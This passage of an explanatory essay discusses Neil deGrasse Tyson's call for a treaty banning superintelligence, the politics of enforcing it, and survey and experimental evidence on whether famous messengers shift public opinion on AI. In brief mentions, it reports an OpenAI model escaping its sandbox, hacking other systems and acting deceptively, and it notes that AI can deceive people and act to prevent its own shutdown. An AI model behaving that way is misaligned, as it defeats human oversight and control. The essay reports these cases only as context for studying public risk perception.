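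A less powerful AI might provide the warning instead, by causing a disaster serious enough to frighten governments into a treaty without killing everyone. This is the best hope for Tyson's argument. But he also expects people to get used to each new kind of AI. If companies keep fixing faults after release, as Schmidt said they do, each repair gives people a reason to expect that the next fault will be fixable too. They may therefore be less alarmed when AI reaches the branch Tyson wants to ban.

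Schmidt's red line might help, because governments could agree on it before a disaster. But if AI took over AI research gradually, it would be hard to tell when the line had been crossed. Callison-Burch was already describing Claude Code as a competent research assistant, and nobody on the panel said how much help from AI would count as crossing the line.

### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

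Mutual assured destruction stops people from using weapons they already have, whereas Tyson's treaty would have to stop them from building superintelligence at all. A nuclear attacker fears retaliation, but according to Soares, anyone who succeeds in building a superintelligence will be killed by it. That ought to make restraint easier, since nobody gains by building a machine that kills them, but only if the builders believe it would. Schmidt, for one, thinks superintelligence can be contained.

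A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a government values winning the race to superintelligence at +10, losing it at −10 and human extinction at −100, and puts the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it, at *p*. If its rival keeps to the treaty, complying is worth 0 and cheating is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is positive when *p* is below about 9 percent. The government would therefore cheat if it put the risk at 5 percent, but not if it put the risk at 20 percent.

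If the government expects its rival to cheat, staying out is worth −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, because it either loses the race or dies with everyone else. Joining in, with an even chance of winning, is worth −100*p*, which is better unless disaster is certain. The numbers are invented, and racing would look worse if a second competitor made the first more careless. But they show why fear alone won't sustain a treaty, and why each government also needs good evidence that the others are complying.

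The Outer Space Treaty was easier to agree to than a ban on superintelligence would be, because countries barely needed nuclear weapons in space, while many of them badly want superintelligence. Tyson explained to Rogan that a bomb in orbit is a poor weapon, because a satellite passes over only some places, while a missile from the ground can reach any city in less than 45 minutes. The introduction to Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast interview with Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of Soares's institute, describes two attractions of superintelligence: it might speed up medicine and science, and it would concentrate extraordinary power in whoever controlled it.

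Software also seems harder to police than warheads, because anyone can copy it and satellites can't count the copies. But inspectors could look for the data centres and chips used to train the largest models, much as nuclear inspectors look for uranium enrichment plants. Crawford told the panel that the big technology companies were spending the equivalent of about 20 Manhattan Projects a year on AI infrastructure. The need for so much hardware is probably the best evidence for Soares's claim that a treaty would be easier than nuclear arms control. That evidence would be weaker if developers learned to train equally capable models on much less hardware, since inspectors would then have to watch many more sites.

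Tyson's wish to keep the rest of AI going makes inspection harder. A data centre full of chips can run a medical model one month and train a more powerful general model the next, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Companies could keep improving specialized systems like AlphaFold under a ban on larger models, so Schmidt went too far when he warned the panel that such a ban would "stop all progress". But the dangerous branch is hard to separate from the others, because companies are trying to make the general models behind chatbots and programming assistants smarter than people. A treaty would have to set a limit on how capable those models may become, and Tyson did not suggest one.

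Soares has also argued for a ban to other audiences. On a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, he said that the United States, China and other countries should join to stop superintelligence. At the debate he said that people in Silicon Valley were already spooked, but that Washington still thought AI was about self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. He hoped that Washington would be spooked too by 2030. Tyson expects governments to act as the danger becomes real, whereas Soares wants them to act before a disaster, on the warnings of people who work with the technology.

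## Does a famous scientist's view of AI move the public?

Tyson isn't one of the insiders Soares wants governments to listen to, but he has a much larger audience than most of them, and governments may also listen to voters. Nobody seems to have argued at length about how much he sways that audience.

Some think a trusted science communicator can calm or alarm people who never read AI researchers. *Neil DeGrasse Tyson Calls for International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence Development*, from gentic.news, comes closest to saying this about Tyson. It called his change of mind notable because he was known as a technological optimist. If that reputation lends weight to his warning, it presumably lent weight to his reassurances too.

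Others think events and direct experience drive opinion, regardless of who is speaking. Engagious, a consultancy that tests political messages, found that a real incident persuaded people whom famous names had failed to persuade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers long before they heard much about the risk of extinction.

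One can also regard an astrophysicist's opinion of AI as weak evidence, whichever way it points. gentic.news leans this way too, complaining that Tyson's statement "doesn't engage with the technical realities of AI development". The site can consistently hold this view and still think his opinion influences the public, since weak evidence can persuade people.

### How the treaty clip spread

The debate at the American Museum of Natural History sold out, but most people who know of Tyson's call for a treaty probably saw it in a short clip. TechRadar said the clip was circulating widely and embedded a copy from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. On X, an account called @kimmonismus posted the quotation with the comment "How far the mighty have fallen", which gentic.news took as disagreement. TechRadar's writer was kinder, saying the call stood out for its clarity and wasn't absurd, given how often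 regulation arrives late.

Neither outlet says how many people watched the clip, and a handful of reactions can't show how the public responded. Reddit users who discuss ChatGPT and people who follow AI accounts on X are already interested in AI, so the clip's early audience probably included few people who never read about it.

The clip also left out Tyson's enthusiasm for the rest of AI, which was most of what TMZ's audience saw in September 2026. *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026) reported that he wanted "doomsday worriers" to slow down and thought people shouldn't pull the plug on AI just because there is a chance it will kill everyone. He can believe this and still want a treaty against one branch of AI, but a TMZ reader who had missed the clip could easily think he was still offering his old reassurance.

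No published study appears to have measured Tyson's effect on public opinion about AI. The closest evidence comes from surveys about trust and experiments with other messengers.

### Whom people listen to about AI

Science communicators were among the top three sources of information about AI, along with social media and traditional news, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute. For guidance on safety, though, respondents most trusted AI researchers at universities, and one in five trusted nobody. So people may enjoy hearing Tyson talk about AI but look elsewhere when they want to know whether it is safe.

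The pollster also quizzed respondents on what AI can already do. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. "Just unplug it" would sound most convincing to people who don't know about these abilities. But science communicators were a leading source of information mainly for the quarter of respondents with the best scores, while everyone else relied on social media and traditional news. This casts some doubt on the idea that communicators influence people who hear from nobody better informed.

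Better-informed respondents were more worried. Of those with high scores, 79 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those with low scores. The survey cannot show whether science communicators made people worried or whether worried people seek out science communicators.

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) also found trust in scientists. In that poll, 54 percent trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 47 percent for the general public and 36 percent for Congress. Only 13 percent trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", but that figure excludes people who trusted them "some". The pollster did not ask whether an astrophysicist counts as an independent scientist on AI.

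Tyson's distance from the field might help him, because the American public sees AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in 2025. His appeal may also vary by party. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found in a survey of 2,519 adults that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, although AI itself was not a polarized issue.

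### What experiments on messengers have found

An experiment can check whether the messenger makes any difference, while surveys of trust record only what people say about messengers. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text about AI's effect on the environment, a negative one, or nothing. They attributed each text to either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to +100.

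| Text | Change when a scientist delivered it | Change when a journalist delivered it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content had a considerable effect on people, but the messenger had almost none. The messenger mattered for only one of the many outcomes the researchers measured, people's interest in an AI-enabled fridge, and one such result among many could easily be due to chance.

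This is the most direct experiment on the question, but its results apply only partly to Tyson. The scientist in it was not famous. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists' authority. Participants also answered right after reading, whereas Tyson's listeners heard him over a decade.

In another result, the negative text lowered people's expectations of what AI will do for humanity in general by 10.5 points, while the positive text had no measurable effect on them. This result may matter more for Tyson because, if it holds for other subjects, his warning could affect people's wider opinions of AI more than his reassurances did. Brodeur and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation, that their positive text was mostly about saving energy in buildings while their negative text was about AI more broadly.

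A 2017 meta-analysis of celebrity endorsement pooled 46 experiments with 10,357 participants and found no significant effect overall (d = 0.04, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers). Celebrity endorsements did improve attitudes to what was endorsed when compared with no endorsement (d = 0.24). This means that a randomly chosen person who saw the endorsement would have a warmer attitude than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the endorsement had no effect. Intentions and behavior did not change on average.

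Celebrity endorsements were more effective when the celebrity suited what they endorsed and when the audience didn't already know about it. By that logic, Tyson would have had more influence in 2015, when few people had a settled view of AI, than in 2026. But the celebrities in these experiments were actors, models, athletes, musicians and television hosts, and they mostly appeared in advertisements. Tyson isn't paid for his view on superintelligence, and he gives reasons for it.

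Tyson is also a podcaster, so he might be closer to the influencers studied in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social media influencers*. It covered 135 experiments and found that influencers increased engagement and the intention to buy more than conventional celebrities did. Part of the effect came from credibility, which Tyson has. But the research is about marketing, so it is weak evidence on whether he could change how much people fear extinction.

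A simple experiment could test Tyson's own influence. Researchers would show the same argument to three random groups, naming Tyson as the speaker to one, an AI researcher to another and nobody to the third. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.24 between two groups, they would need roughly 270 people in each. For d = 0.1, which is more plausible for a single clip, they would need nearly 1,600.

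### Whether events matter more

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports how groups of conservatives and liberals responded to messages about AI by turning a dial up or down as they listened. In late July, Engagious told them that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

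For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. The consultancy reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect", making risks that had sounded like fearmongering sound real.

Engagious tested the script in focus groups and gives no figures for the effect. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. The messengers it dropped were executives with products to sell, so the result is little evidence of how people respond to a scientist with nothing to sell.

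Most of the participants had never heard of the incident until Engagious told them about it. People with large audiences can help by making such incidents known, and on this evidence Tyson would do more to change minds by describing one on StarTalk than by announcing that he is worried.

The subject of a warning matters as well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk, the subject of Tyson's call for a treaty, came last in every demographic group, though this was before the incidents of 2026. Still, Engagious found that most of the conservative men who worried that China would not restrain itself supported a binding international agreement, which is what Tyson proposed.

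### What the polls can show

Americans are worried about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data, all of which recruited people at random. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll that also found Americans worried. The questions differ a good deal across these surveys.

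| Poll | Subject or wording of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, 37% equally both |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Whether AI will do more good or more harm | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
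| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | The speed of AI's development | 64% too fast |

Only the September Quinnipiac question is about the danger that changed Tyson's mind. Roser adds the "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned" answers and concludes that 73 percent of Americans believe AI could threaten human survival. That is fair, but "could potentially" is a weak claim, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. The 38 percent who were very concerned are a better guide to how many people might want a treaty.

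Wording also changes how partisan the issue looks. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of seven points. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", a gap of 24 points.

Nobody knows how worried people would have been about AI without Tyson's years of reassurance, so their worry doesn't show that he had no effect. According to Pew Research Center, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in 2023, as ChatGPT caught on, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. These figures can't show whether his reassurance made the 2023 jump slightly smaller.

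If Tyson reached one adult in five and talked one in twenty of them out of their concern, Pew's figure would be one point lower. The survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of nearly two points either way, so it could not detect that change, even though about 2.7 million people would have changed their minds. For the same reason, the rise from 50 percent in 2025 to 52 percent in June 2026, three months after the treaty call, is not evidence that the call worked.

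Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked people why they rejected a statement by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only 8.8 percent said that AI would be under our control. More said that other problems mattered more, or that AI would not cause extinction. Tyson's off-switch argument therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason doubters are unworried, although people can be reassured by an argument and then forget it. The survey didn't measure Tyson's own influence.

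### Whether his opinion is evidence

Tyson has no research record in AI, and anyone may discount his views for that reason. But it is inconsistent to dismiss his reassurances because he is an astrophysicist and then cite his treaty call as expert support, or to quote him against the doomsayers until 2025 and then question his credentials in 2026.

Tyson's change of mind may still show that an argument can persuade an outsider. He had publicly defended the opposite view for a decade, so agreeing with Soares was harder for him, and his agreement is more informative than that of a celebrity who had never thought about the matter. But Schmidt and Rush heard the same debate and kept their views, and panellists who do that don't end up in viral clips.

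It is also unclear whether persuading outsiders counts as a success. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event about Soares's book, held in March 2026, the same month as Tyson's debate. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

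The audience chose to come and there was no comparison group, so the figures are weak evidence about the general public. The pattern is equally consistent with a good argument that experts had already taken into account and a weak argument whose flaws only experts could see. Tyson was closer to the newcomers than to the experts, so his conversion doesn't show which it was.
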